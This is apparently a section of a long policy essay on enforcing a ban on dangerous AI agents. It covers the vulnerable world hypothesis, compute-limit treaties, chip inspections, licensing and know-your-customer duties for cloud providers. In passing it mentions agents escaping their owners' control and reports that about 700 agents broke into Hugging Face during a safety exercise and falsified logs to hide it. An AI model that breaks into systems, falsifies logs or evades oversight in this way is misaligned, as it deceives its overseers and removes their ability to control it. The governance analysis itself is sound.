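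Once millions of people can build a dangerous agent, the state has to rely mainly on stopping builders before they finish. In Bostrom's terms, a danger from a few powerful actors calls for global governance, and a danger from the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves, calls for preventive policing. AI agents could pose the first danger initially and the second later, as they become cheaper to build. Global governance would still matter then, because a single state that failed to police its own population would endanger every other state.

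The change may be gradual. Bostrom notes that a dangerous technology may at first require special equipment and expertise, perhaps for several years. During that time, carefully screening the people who work with it can reduce the risk considerably and give governments time to prepare other measures.

### Builders who mean well

Some people would break a ban because they sincerely thought it was wrong. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analyse situations in which any one member of a group can take an action that affects everyone. They assume that all the members want what is best for the world and that their judgments are right on average, with random errors. Even if the action is harmful, someone who overestimates its value may take it, and a larger group is more likely to contain such a person. They call this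 the unilateralist's curse.

In the model, each person estimates an action's true value with some random error. Suppose the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the true value is −1, so the action is clearly harmful. Each person then has about a 16% chance of judging it beneficial. The chance that at least one person goes ahead is about 50% with four people and about 97% with twenty. The formula is the same as before, but p is now the probability of an honest mistake.

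One example is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people could have released them, but in 1859 a landowner called Thomas Austin did so because he wanted to hunt them and be reminded of home. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. In another example, staff at the American magazine *The Progressive* pieced together the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb in the late 1970s and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy was making the Cold War worse. Only four governments are thought to have known the mechanism at the time, and each had decided to keep it secret.

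The unilateralist's curse could affect a ban well before millions of people can train agents. Suppose ten companies each have a model capable of running a banned agent, and each has a 10% chance of deciding that publishing its weights would benefit the world. The chance that at least one company publishes is 65%. Anyone who can download and run the weights could then build such an agent, even if the other nine companies thought publication was a mistake.

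Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies, including sharing and discussing evidence, or agreeing to accept a majority vote. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA until they could meet to discuss its safety, and the pause held until that meeting the following year. A handful of laboratories could do something similar, but millions of strangers could not, because they don't know who the others are.

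A person can also allow for the curse without talking to anyone. Someone who is about to act can reason that if everybody else has declined, he has probably overestimated the benefits. In one version of the model, a person acting alone should go ahead whenever the estimated value is above zero, but with four people each should wait for an estimate above 1. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, rejects the idea that the curse applies to agents simply because they are agents. The essay is right that careful reasoning can reduce the problem, but with millions of builders, one person who does not reason this way may be enough to break the ban.

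Unilateral action has also done a lot of good. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much of what people now regard as progress came from dissidents whom most of their contemporaries opposed. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, although most of his colleagues with access to them presumably would not have done so. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites this concession against their argument. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures.

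The historical record is a good reason not to suppress independent action in general. It is weaker evidence against stopping an agent that could do irreparable harm, because the world survived the mistakes in that record and often corrected them. Still, enforcers who stopped 499 builders out of 500 would also stop any who were right about the benefits of their agents, which is a real drawback of the ban.

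### Whether banned agents fit the hypothesis

An agent that obeys a malicious owner fits Type-1 if it is destructive enough and easy enough to build. The physicist Michael Nielsen argues in *ASI existential risk*, a talk about artificial superintelligence (ASI), that the basic problem is the power such systems would give people and the lower barriers to making dangerous technologies. He thinks many people have dismissed the risk because they find it implausible that an AI would escape human control, but if he is right about the basic problem, an AI could be dangerous even under its owner's control.

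A careless builder falls outside the strict definition of Type-1 because he is not part of the apocalyptic residual. But if agents can escape control, his agent may do as much damage as a malicious builder's, and careless people are likely to far outnumber malicious ones. An ordinary motive such as money would be enough for them to build one. Bostrom guesses that a gain of less than 1% of yearly income might persuade half the world's population to do something that contributed to global damage. An agent that earned money for its owner could offer much more than that, and most owners would probably believe theirs was safe.

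Carelessness could therefore raise p a great deal. If p were one in ten thousand, 5,000 licensed firms would have a 39% chance of at least one violation a year. At the same p, five million builders would make about 500 attempts a year, and enforcers would have to stop 99.998% of them to keep the yearly chance of a completed violation at 1%. But careless builders mostly have jobs and families and don't want to go to prison, so penalties should deter many of them. A law could also offer them a legal service that does much the same work as the banned agents.

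All these figures treat every finished agent as a disaster. Suppose instead that a finished agent causes a catastrophe with probability c, and that defences contain it the rest of the time. The yearly chance of catastrophe is then

1 − (1 − pc)^N

With 5 million builders and a p of one in a million, a c of one in 500 keeps this chance at about 1% even if enforcers stop nobody. Containing 499 agents out of 500 therefore lowers the chance as much as stopping 499 builders out of 500. If enforcers instead stopped 95% of attempts and defences contained 96% of the agents that got through, the chance would again be about 1%. Both targets are hard, but they are much closer than 499 out of 500 to what police forces and security engineers might achieve.

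The case for monitoring everyone is much weaker if defences can contain a single rogue agent, because the state can then tolerate some failures and punish the people responsible afterwards. Drexler's plan to limit what agents can physically do, described earlier, is therefore a serious alternative to finding every builder. But a flaw that lets one agent through a defence may let through every other agent that finds it, so failures of containment may not be independent. Contained agents may also do some damage, and enough small disasters can add up to a large one. In Bostrom's story of easy bombs, hundreds of people each destroy a city, and together they devastate civilization.

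### How rare the motive would have to be

A common objection is that hardly anyone wants to cause a global catastrophe. Most terrorists want something else, such as territory or a change of government, and a state can sometimes negotiate with them. People who want destruction for its own sake are rarer and may be isolated and incompetent. They must also have the means while they still have the motive. Critics add that dangerous knowledge has been available for decades without producing a catastrophe on the scale Bostrom describes.

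The objection is right about most people, but with 5 million builders, the motive to violate the ban would have to be extremely rare for the ban to hold. If each builder had a one in ten million chance of violating it in a given year, the chance of at least one violation that year would still be about 39%. That falls to 1% only when each builder's chance is about one in 500 million. Nobody knows whether the true figure is that low. People with the skill and money to build agents are not a random sample, and they may have more to lose than most.

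Hackers have shut down city services to extort money, and others have caused economic damage out of ideology or curiosity. This is some evidence that people with odd or hostile motives use destructive tools when they have them. But Bostrom accepts that far fewer people would use a nuclear weapon than would break into a computer, because the consequences are so much worse. The absence of a catastrophe so far is only limited comfort, because the most destructive weapons have been hard to make and few people could have used them.

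### Whether the world is vulnerable

Others object that the hypothesis applies only if technological development continues, and that governments could stop some dangerous technologies from arriving. Bostrom partly agrees. He thinks a complete halt to invention would be unrealistic and itself a catastrophe, but he supports restraint in particular fields. For example, he would discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers, because slightly cheaper nuclear power would not make up for easier bomb-making. Even a month's delay could matter if the technology posed a large risk every month until defences were ready. A ban on agents is itself such a restraint, so the objection is mainly a reason to impose the ban early, while it can still work without mass surveillance.

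Technology might also continue to advance without ever producing a black ball. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, calls this the Friendly World Hypothesis, the rough opposite of the Vulnerable World Hypothesis. It holds that humanity is extremely unlikely ever to acquire capabilities that make its own destruction nearly inevitable, even under present policing and governance. Nielsen sees a continuum of positions between the two hypotheses. He thinks people disagree mainly about whether anyone will find "recipes for ruin", meaning simple, easily executed and immensely destructive procedures that are almost impossible to govern.

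Nielsen illustrates how such a recipe could escape notice with an imaginary planet that has a carbon dioxide atmosphere and a surface covered in magnesium dust. A thin layer of inert magnesium oxide coats each grain. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary fires, so the inhabitants have never seen one. But if someone made a little oxygen and an intense spark, the magnesium would ignite. It burns hot enough to break down carbon dioxide and release more oxygen, so the fire could spread across the planet. The inhabitants would have no reason to suspect this until they understood a good deal of chemistry, and by then starting the fire would be easy. Nielsen made only basic checks of the chemistry, but the example does not depend on the details.

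Nielsen disputes the argument that if there were an easy route to destruction, chance would already have led to it. Chance explores only a minute fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, Nielsen replies, while people who understand a subject can go straight to the dangerous ones. The reply is fair, but it shows only that undiscovered recipes for destruction are possible, not how likely they are.

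Nielsen does not think anyone can test Bostrom's hypothesis in the usual way, because it concerns all possible future technologies. Inventing a recipe for ruin would be evidence against the friendly view, but it would not prove that disaster had been nearly inevitable. People therefore rely on intuitions from their own fields, and he expects a security expert and an economist to have very different ones. Nielsen implicitly believed in a friendly world for most of his life but has come to doubt it.

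He first thought that the laws of physics and the level of technology determined whether recipes for ruin existed. He now thinks the rest of the environment matters too. Fire is much less dangerous in a city with fire-resistant materials, a fire brigade and building laws, and the danger from a new germ depends on people's immunity. Likewise, the probability c in the formula depends on both the banned agent and the defences around it, so it can fall as computer security improves, even if the agent stays the same.

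A government can decide what to do about agents without settling whether the urn contains a black ball. Bostrom says only that the reason for stronger policing grows roughly in proportion to the probability that his hypothesis is true, and he leaves the downsides of such policing out of the calculation. For agents, the government can ask more specific questions. Engineers can get a rough idea of c by testing an agent against existing defences. Estimating p is much harder until many people can build one, and by then it may be too late to choose a milder form of enforcement.

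## A few laboratories: treaties, inspectors and audits

To enforce a ban against a few large laboratories, the states that host them sign a treaty, pass laws that bind their own companies, and check each other's compliance. The checks matter because a state that stops alone gains little time. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A joint pause by the two countries that left everyone else free to continue might gain a couple of years.

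Scher and colleagues at MIRI wrote the most detailed plan for this stage, a draft treaty with a commentary on each article. The idea of verifying such a treaty through the chips goes back to Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023).

### How inspectors could catch a forbidden training run

Shavit assumed that a laboratory might want to break the rules, but only if it could appear to comply. An inspector who walks through its data centre learns little, because a forbidden training run uses the same machines as a permitted one and differs at most in its code and data. Shavit therefore wanted the chips to keep records.

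In his scheme, software built into each chip occasionally saves a copy of the model weights in the chip's memory. The laboratory keeps a record of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors then pick some chips at random and check whether the laboratory's declared runs would have produced the saved weights. Weights that match no declared run are evidence of a secret one. The laboratory can keep its models and data confidential because it hands over short digital fingerprints of the files and takes part in the check.

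Inspectors can keep their work manageable by checking a random sample of chips. Suppose a laboratory owns 10,000 chips and has used 1,000 of them for a forbidden run. An inspector who examines 50 chips at random has about a 99.5% chance (1 − 0.9^50) of picking at least one of those used in the run. But sampling cannot reveal chips that the inspector doesn't know about, so governments would also have to track each chip from the factory.

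Shavit presented this as a design with open problems, including how to prove that a given training record produced a given set of weights. He deliberately limited it to specialised data-centre chips and excluded personal computers, because he considered policing what citizens do on their own machines "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". The design also can't stop a forbidden model from spreading once it exists, because people can copy the weights undetectably.

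### The limits in the draft agreement

Scher and colleagues want to prevent superintelligence, which they define as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They would prefer to limit a model's capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict them before training, so they propose limiting compute instead.

Under the draft, nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 operations. For a run of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, the developer must submit all its code and data in advance and use only techniques on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must also both agree in writing before the run starts. Smaller runs need no permission. Further training of an existing model may not exceed 10^23 operations.

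Developers were already exceeding the upper limit in 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. The limit would also have covered all eight open-weight models mentioned earlier that a limit of 10^25 would miss. Scher and colleagues set it low because better methods will make a model of that size more capable each year.

A second limit applies to hardware. Any group of connected chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s must be kept in a declared facility that inspectors monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. In good conditions they perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, which adds up to 10^22 in a week and 10^24 in two years. Someone who stayed just under the hardware limit could train a small model unobserved, but training a forbidden one would take years.

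These rules would not ban agents, because they restrict methods that change a model's weights but not prompting. Anyone could still connect an existing model to tools and run it in a loop. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations, and Scher and colleagues concede that nobody can stop people from using those whose weights are public. The training limits could therefore keep agents below a certain level of ability only if governments adopted the limits before any available model reached that level. Scher and colleagues make a similar point about the systems they target, arguing that once somebody has trained one that can do catastrophic harm when it runs, governments have to control inference as well as training.

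### Finding the chips and tracking new ones

Governments would first have to find the chips that already exist. The draft gives each state 120 days to list its clusters above the 16-chip limit and bring them into declared facilities. Owners keep their chips, but large data centres are monitored where they are, and owners of small clusters move them into larger buildings and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

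Scher and colleagues calculate how quickly clusters of different sizes could reach the two training limits, and suggest when authorities should have found them.

| Cluster size in H100s | Time to 10^22 operations | Time to 10^24 operations | Target for finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | under 3 hours | day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | day 1 |
| 1,000 | under 3 hours | 12 days | day 10 |
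| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | never |

The two-year target for the smallest clusters conflicts with the treaty's own 120-day deadline, which suggests the deadline is too optimistic for those clusters. But most chips are in large data centres, so authorities could bring the majority under monitoring quickly.

The biggest data centres are hard to hide. One H100 chip draws about 700 watts, roughly as much as an average American home, and a centre with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much power as a small city. Satellites can detect the transmission lines and waste heat. Inspectors might still have to visit aluminium smelters, which use comparable amounts of power, to check that nobody has converted one into a data centre. For smaller sites, authorities would rely on sales records, interviews with technicians and undercover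 purchases.

Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a centre with 10,000 chips, but they are unsure about one with 1,000. A centre of that size could pass the upper limit in 12 days. They estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, and nobody has a full list of their locations. One small violation might do little harm at first, because a model trained with 10^24 operations would be weaker than many that already exist. A similar violation would be more serious later, as training methods improved.

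New chips are easier to follow. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. Only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest patterns on these processors, and two or three firms make most of the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors would follow each chip from the factory through sale to installation, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. China is building its own supply chain, so there will be more factories to monitor, but still only a few.

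### Which checks exist and which are still research

States could begin much of this monitoring with the satellites, customs records, security cameras and inspectors they already have. Engineers can also prevent large training runs by fitting data centres with slow cables. With the methods of 2025, such a data centre can serve users but can hardly train anything large. Better methods of distributed training would defeat this check.

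No one has yet built chips that reliably report on their own use and that a hostile government could not tamper with. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that developing them would take two to five years. Producing enough of them to replace existing chips could take about four more years, though Scher and colleagues hope engineers could adapt the existing ones in one or two. Until then, either inspectors would have to be at each site at all times or the owners would have to switch the chips off. Occasional visits would not be enough, because a large centre can complete a forbidden run in an afternoon.

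It is also unclear how well anyone could monitor inference. AI companies already scan requests for signs that a user wants to make a biological weapon, but Scher and colleagues do not know whether such scanning is comprehensive. In August 2025 they thought the problem could wait, because existing models did not obviously seem able to help much in creating superintelligence. A ban on agents would need monitoring sooner, because agents do their work through inference and limits on new training would not restrain agents that people can already run. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describes how nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide it.

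### Limits on research

The draft's ban on some research is the part most likely to offend scientists. It would cover better ways to train general-purpose models, training methods that work across scattered sites, and more efficient AI chips. States would have to stop people from doing, funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

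Scher and colleagues dislike this measure but consider it necessary, and a simple calculation supports them. If the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, so does the size of the largest cluster that a state can safely leave unmonitored. A limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about 5 after one year, 2 after two years and less than 1 after three. At Ho's estimate of a tenfold yearly fall, the limit would reach a single chip in about 15 months. The treaty would then have to cover ordinary computers, so limits on hardware alone would work for only a few years.

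Enforcing a limit on research is much harder than counting machines. The draft relies on interviews with researchers, protection for whistleblowers and auditors inside organisations whose work is close to what is banned. Inspectors could also examine permitted training runs for unfamiliar techniques, which would suggest secret research. A large programme with hundreds of staff would probably attract attention, but Scher and colleagues admit that a few people using ordinary hardware to work on an entirely different approach to AI might go unnoticed.

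### Violations, military sites and states that refuse

A state that suspects another of cheating can demand an explanation, which the other must give within five days. It can also ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to an undeclared site. The host must open the site within 24 hours of the order, and no country has to accept more than 20 such visits a year.

An inspection order requires the consent of every member of the treaty's Executive Council, and at first the only members are the United States and China. As worded, the treaty would let either country veto an inspection of its own territory. A treaty meant to reassure two rivals should not give the suspected country that power, even though a veto would look suspicious and each side would keep gathering its own intelligence. Negotiators could fix this by denying the suspected country a vote on the inspection.

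Military sites pose a similar problem. Armed forces and intelligence agencies own large data centres, often for work unrelated to AI, and will not want foreigners inside. The draft relies more on automated monitoring at these sites and gives inspectors less access. The military would probably block the treaty without that concession, but a military base is also the obvious place for a government to cheat. Satellites would still show the power supply of a very large base, and the draft offers asylum to insiders who report violations. Neither gives much assurance about a smaller site with carefully chosen staff.

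Countries that refuse to join would lose access to AI chips and the machines for making them, while members could keep theirs under supervision. This is a real incentive to join, because almost every country depends on imported chips. If a country still refused, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its facilities. Scher and colleagues point to Stuxnet, a computer program that reportedly destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges, and to the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

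These threats may work against a small state with one large data centre. They are much less credible against the United States or China, where an attack on a data centre could start a war between nuclear powers. Under the draft, a country that withdraws must also give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large clusters, but a government that had decided to race would have little reason to obey. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and went on to build nuclear weapons under sanctions. The two leading countries both have to want the agreement to last, and inspections can help only by removing each side's fear that the other is cheating.

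### What nuclear inspectors count

Nuclear treaties are the main reason to think rivals would accept such inspections. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) measure how much uranium and plutonium a country has and compare the results with its records. They monitor more than 700 declared facilities, with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Monitoring is feasible because producing the material for a bomb takes large, specialised plants.

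Under arms-control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, inspectors counted missiles and warheads. The START I treaty of 1991 limited each side to 6,000 deployed warheads. Inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years, and each side gave the other the locations of its weapons and nearly all the data that its missiles transmitted during tests. Under an earlier treaty on medium-range missiles, inspectors could not enter former missile factories, but they waited outside and could weigh and sometimes X-ray the lorries that came out. Shavit concludes from START that a country will let a rival inspect its most sensitive weapons if it gains certainty about the rival's weapons in return.

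The nuclear treaties are a limited precedent. START left both countries with thousands of warheads, so neither had to give up the means of deterring the other. The treaty on medium-range missiles abolished a class of weapon, but each side kept other ways to deliver a warhead, and the United States withdrew in 2019, saying that Russia had violated it. A ban on advanced agents would require both powers to give up a technology that each hopes will make it richer and stronger.

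Like nuclear material, AI chips come from a few plants and are conspicuous in large quantities. The same chips can serve peaceful or dangerous purposes, just as the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a power station or, if they run for longer, for a bomb. Chips are easier to control in one respect, because they usually last only a few years. A country cut off from new ones would gradually lose its capacity, whereas plutonium remains usable for a very long time.

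Other differences make chips harder to control. An inspector can measure how enriched a sample of uranium is, but a chip looks the same before and after a forbidden training run. Each bomb needs its own plutonium, while a single set of weights can be copied any number of times. Physics sets a minimum amount of plutonium for a bomb, but no comparable minimum is known for the compute needed to build a dangerous agent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty could also survive some failures. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it and built bombs, but no global catastrophe followed. Scher and colleagues think a single superintelligence anywhere could be fatal, in which case enforcement would need a much better record than nuclear inspectors have achieved.

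### What governments and companies had agreed by December 2026

The United States and China have begun to discuss the dangers of AI, but they are far from a treaty. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), American officials went to talks in Switzerland in 2024 to discuss runaway AI, but their Chinese counterparts dismissed the danger as academic and complained about export controls on chips. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said the Chinese "naturally" saw any American proposal for limits as a trap. The two countries nevertheless agreed that November to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

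In September 2026 the United States and China went a little further. The White House announced a regular dialogue between them on the risks and benefits of what it calls "super intelligence", and a channel for warning each other about incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the Chinese one says "AI". Both set the next exchange for November.

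Before the two presidents met in Shenzhen that month, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover how to test advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports that President Trump had been reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. After the meeting, Bessent announced an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement restricts how armies use AI but does not limit what companies can build.

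Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that before the warning channel could work, both governments would have to make their own companies report serious incidents and then agree on which ones to pass on. The United States has only begun to consider mandatory reporting. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that a new White House task force will examine whether to require laboratories by law to notify the government of security breaches.

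Six American companies signed a one-page voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. It has no enforcement mechanism. The law firms Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), and Baker Botts, in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), list its four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check those controls, outside auditors, and a committee of independent directors.

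After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said that the companies that signed the accord would hire an external auditor by the end of the year and have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The companies also aim to have the board committees meet by that date. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) names the companies as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic and OpenAI have separately pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

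None of this bans anything. A company's hired auditor checks the company's own controls, whereas the inspectors in the draft treaty could refuse to let a training run begin. Still, auditors who learn how to examine a laboratory's records would be useful if governments later wanted inspectors. Scher and colleagues sketch six stages towards their treaty, with secure communication channels in the second and negotiations on training limits in the third. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

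### Whether this stage spares the population

Enforcement through treaties would leave most people alone. Nobody would inspect homes, and the 16-chip limit is far above what a household owns. Most of the burden would fall on companies that already deal with regulators.

But it would fall heavily on AI researchers. The draft provides for American and Chinese officials to interview people who have worked on restricted topics or now work on related ones, and to keep track of where they are employed. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced work. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, or roughly one person in 100,000 worldwide. States could monitor that many people individually, but a great many of them would have done nothing wrong, and some would have to explain a change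 of job to a foreign government.

Some of this has precedents. In 1994 governments set up a centre to give former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work so that they would not sell their knowledge elsewhere. American law treats certain information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. It is unsettled whether the US constitution permits this, because the government dropped its case against the magazine *The Progressive* before the Supreme Court could rule. Similar secrecy for AI research would affect far more ordinary work, because AI research is much more widespread and commercially useful than bomb design.

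The number of people under watch could also grow. Scher and colleagues estimate that the main chip and hardware companies employ about a million people, and that millions or tens of millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI. If a small group outside the well-known laboratories could make an important discovery, watching 70,000 conference-goers would not be enough, and governments would be tempted to watch more people. But if governments did not restrict research at all, compute needs would fall and the treaty would soon have to cover home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try.

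## Thousands of firms: licences, registers and duties on suppliers

Keeping one inspector on duty day and night takes about five people, allowing for weekends and holidays. If 5,000 firms could build a banned agent, and each needed one American and one Chinese inspector on site at all times, the two countries would need 50,000 inspectors. They would be covering about seven times as many sites as the IAEA monitors. Most of the firms would be ordinary businesses of no interest to a foreign power. Governments usually regulate groups this large, such as pharmacies and explosives dealers, by licensing them.

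### How a licence works

Under a ban on agents, firms would need a licence before doing the legal work closest to what is banned, such as training a capable model or selling access to one. An applicant tells the regulator who owns it, what it plans to do and how it will protect its model weights. If the regulator approves, it sets conditions, which might include keeping records of every training run and stopping models from running unsupervised for long periods. Auditors visit a sample of firms each year and check the records against the machines. If a firm breaks the conditions, the regulator can revoke its licence, and continuing the licensed work is then illegal even if nobody can prove that the firm built an agent.

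Auditing a sample is cheap but leaves long gaps between visits. If auditors visit 500 of the 5,000 firms each year, a firm has a 10% chance of a visit. Even if every visit exposed cheating, a fine would have to be more than ten times the gain from a year of cheating to deter a firm that cares only about profit. If visits exposed half the cheating, it would have to be more than twenty times the gain. Losing a licence is a stronger threat than most fines because it can close the business. But a firm that cheats anyway has a 59% chance of going five years without a visit, which is far too long if a single agent could do irreparable harm.

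People sometimes use "licensing" for weaker rules. Under a registration rule, a firm only has to identify itself before starting work. Reporting rules require it to disclose things such as test results and accidents, and liability makes it pay for harm afterwards. None of these rules lets an official refuse permission in advance. Liability is also a weak deterrent to accidents that cost more than a firm can pay. A firm with $10 million cannot pay for $1 billion of damage, so it has little reason to fear a $1 billion accident more than a $10 million one.

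### What the law required in December 2026

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, relies on registration and reporting rather than licensing. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, as reproduced by Public.Law, bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. But the statement covers little more than the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and the section doesn't require officials to approve the developer. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company the section covers.

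The bill text from the New York State Senate defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and classes a frontier developer as large if its annual revenue is above $500 million. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of their models. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

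The act's definition of catastrophic risk includes models that evade their developers' control and cyberattacks that models carry out without meaningful human oversight. Legislators therefore considered some of the dangers of agents, but the act does not cover most people who could build one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers. Someone who connects another company's model to tools and runs it in a loop therefore has no duties under the act. The act's compute threshold is also at least 17 times the compute used for any of the eight open-weight models described earlier.

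New York had opened its registration portal by late November 2026, and its attorney general had announced an AI enforcement unit, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* compares the RAISE Act with laws in California and Illinois. The table also includes the European Union's AI Act, which has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of tasks.

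| Law | Whom it covers | Main requirements | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers of these models, with extra duties above 10^25 operations | Documentation; above the threshold, also risk assessment, incident reports and security | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Developers above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million | Registration, safety plan, incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
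| California SB 53 | Frontier AI developers | Safety plan, whistleblower protection, incident reports within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier AI developers | Similar to California's, plus independent audits | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |

The European fines are much larger than New York's. The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with annual sales of €20 billion could be fined €600 million. But under the Commission's guidelines, a firm that modifies someone else's model generally counts as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original, and very few modifications use nearly that much.

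Two other Californian bills, both introduced in 2025, are about who checks AI systems. SB 813 proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI systems whose developers chose to apply. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with the state before doing certain audits. As introduced, neither bill would have required developers to get permission before building anything.

Congress has not passed a comprehensive law on AI. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The original bill would have barred states from adding certain duties, but in November one of its sponsors proposed letting stronger state laws stand. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, and its sponsors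 would have to reintroduce it.

None of these laws requires a licence to build an AI agent. China comes closer, because companies there must pass a security assessment and file many generative AI services with the internet regulator before offering them to the public. But a firm can build an agent for its own use without doing either.

### Suppliers as enforcers

An auditor might visit a licensed firm once in ten years, but the company that rents it computers deals with it all the time. Governments already use private companies to check on their customers. Airlines check passengers' identities and turn some away. Know-your-customer rules require banks to establish who their customers are, watch for suspicious transactions and report them. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed similar rules for American companies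 that rent out AI chips over the internet.

The scheme starts with a threshold, which Egan and Heim suggested setting at the amount of compute used to train the leading models of the time, such as GPT-4. Cloud companies bill by the hour for each chip, so they can work out how many operations a customer has bought without looking at the customer's code or data. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, or 3.6 × 10^18 an hour, so the 2.1 × 10^25 operations used to train GPT-4 would take about 5.8 million chip-hours. Egan and Heim suggested warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold, which here would be about 2.9 million and 4.7 million chip-hours. The provider would cut off any customer who reached the threshold without having passed the checks.

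The customer would have to supply proof of incorporation and name its directors and senior managers. It would also have to give the names, dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and identity numbers of its beneficial owners, meaning anyone who owns at least a quarter of the company or has substantial control over it. The provider would check these details against government registers, ask what the compute was for, and find out about anyone the customer was subletting it to. It would then watch for changes, such as when a customer that had said it was serving users began using the compute in a way that looked like training.

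The provider would report to the government only those customers that matched a high-risk profile, for example because they appeared on a sanctions list, had strong links to a country of concern, could not explain where their money came from, or wanted far more compute than the leading models needed. It would also keep records of the customers it accepted and refused. Egan and Heim mention in a footnote that the checks could stop an AI system from renting computers for itself, because every customer would have to be a real legal entity. This would help against an agent that had already escaped.

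A customer could split a large project into pieces below the threshold and use a different provider for each. After American banks began reporting cash transactions above $10,000, customers split their deposits to stay below that amount. Congress made this practice, called structuring, a crime. Cloud companies could catch some structuring by comparing customer lists, using cryptographic methods that reveal only the names on both lists. They would probably need legal protection, because competition law may restrict what rivals can tell each other. Customers could also buy through shell companies, but very large customers are few enough that spot checks would be practical.

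Banking history also shows that suppliers may ignore such duties until a regulator punishes someone. From 1972 to 1985 American regulators did not enforce the reporting rules, and few banks complied. Reports increased sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion in 2022 complying with rules against financial crime. They expected their own scheme to cost far less because it would affect only a handful of customers.

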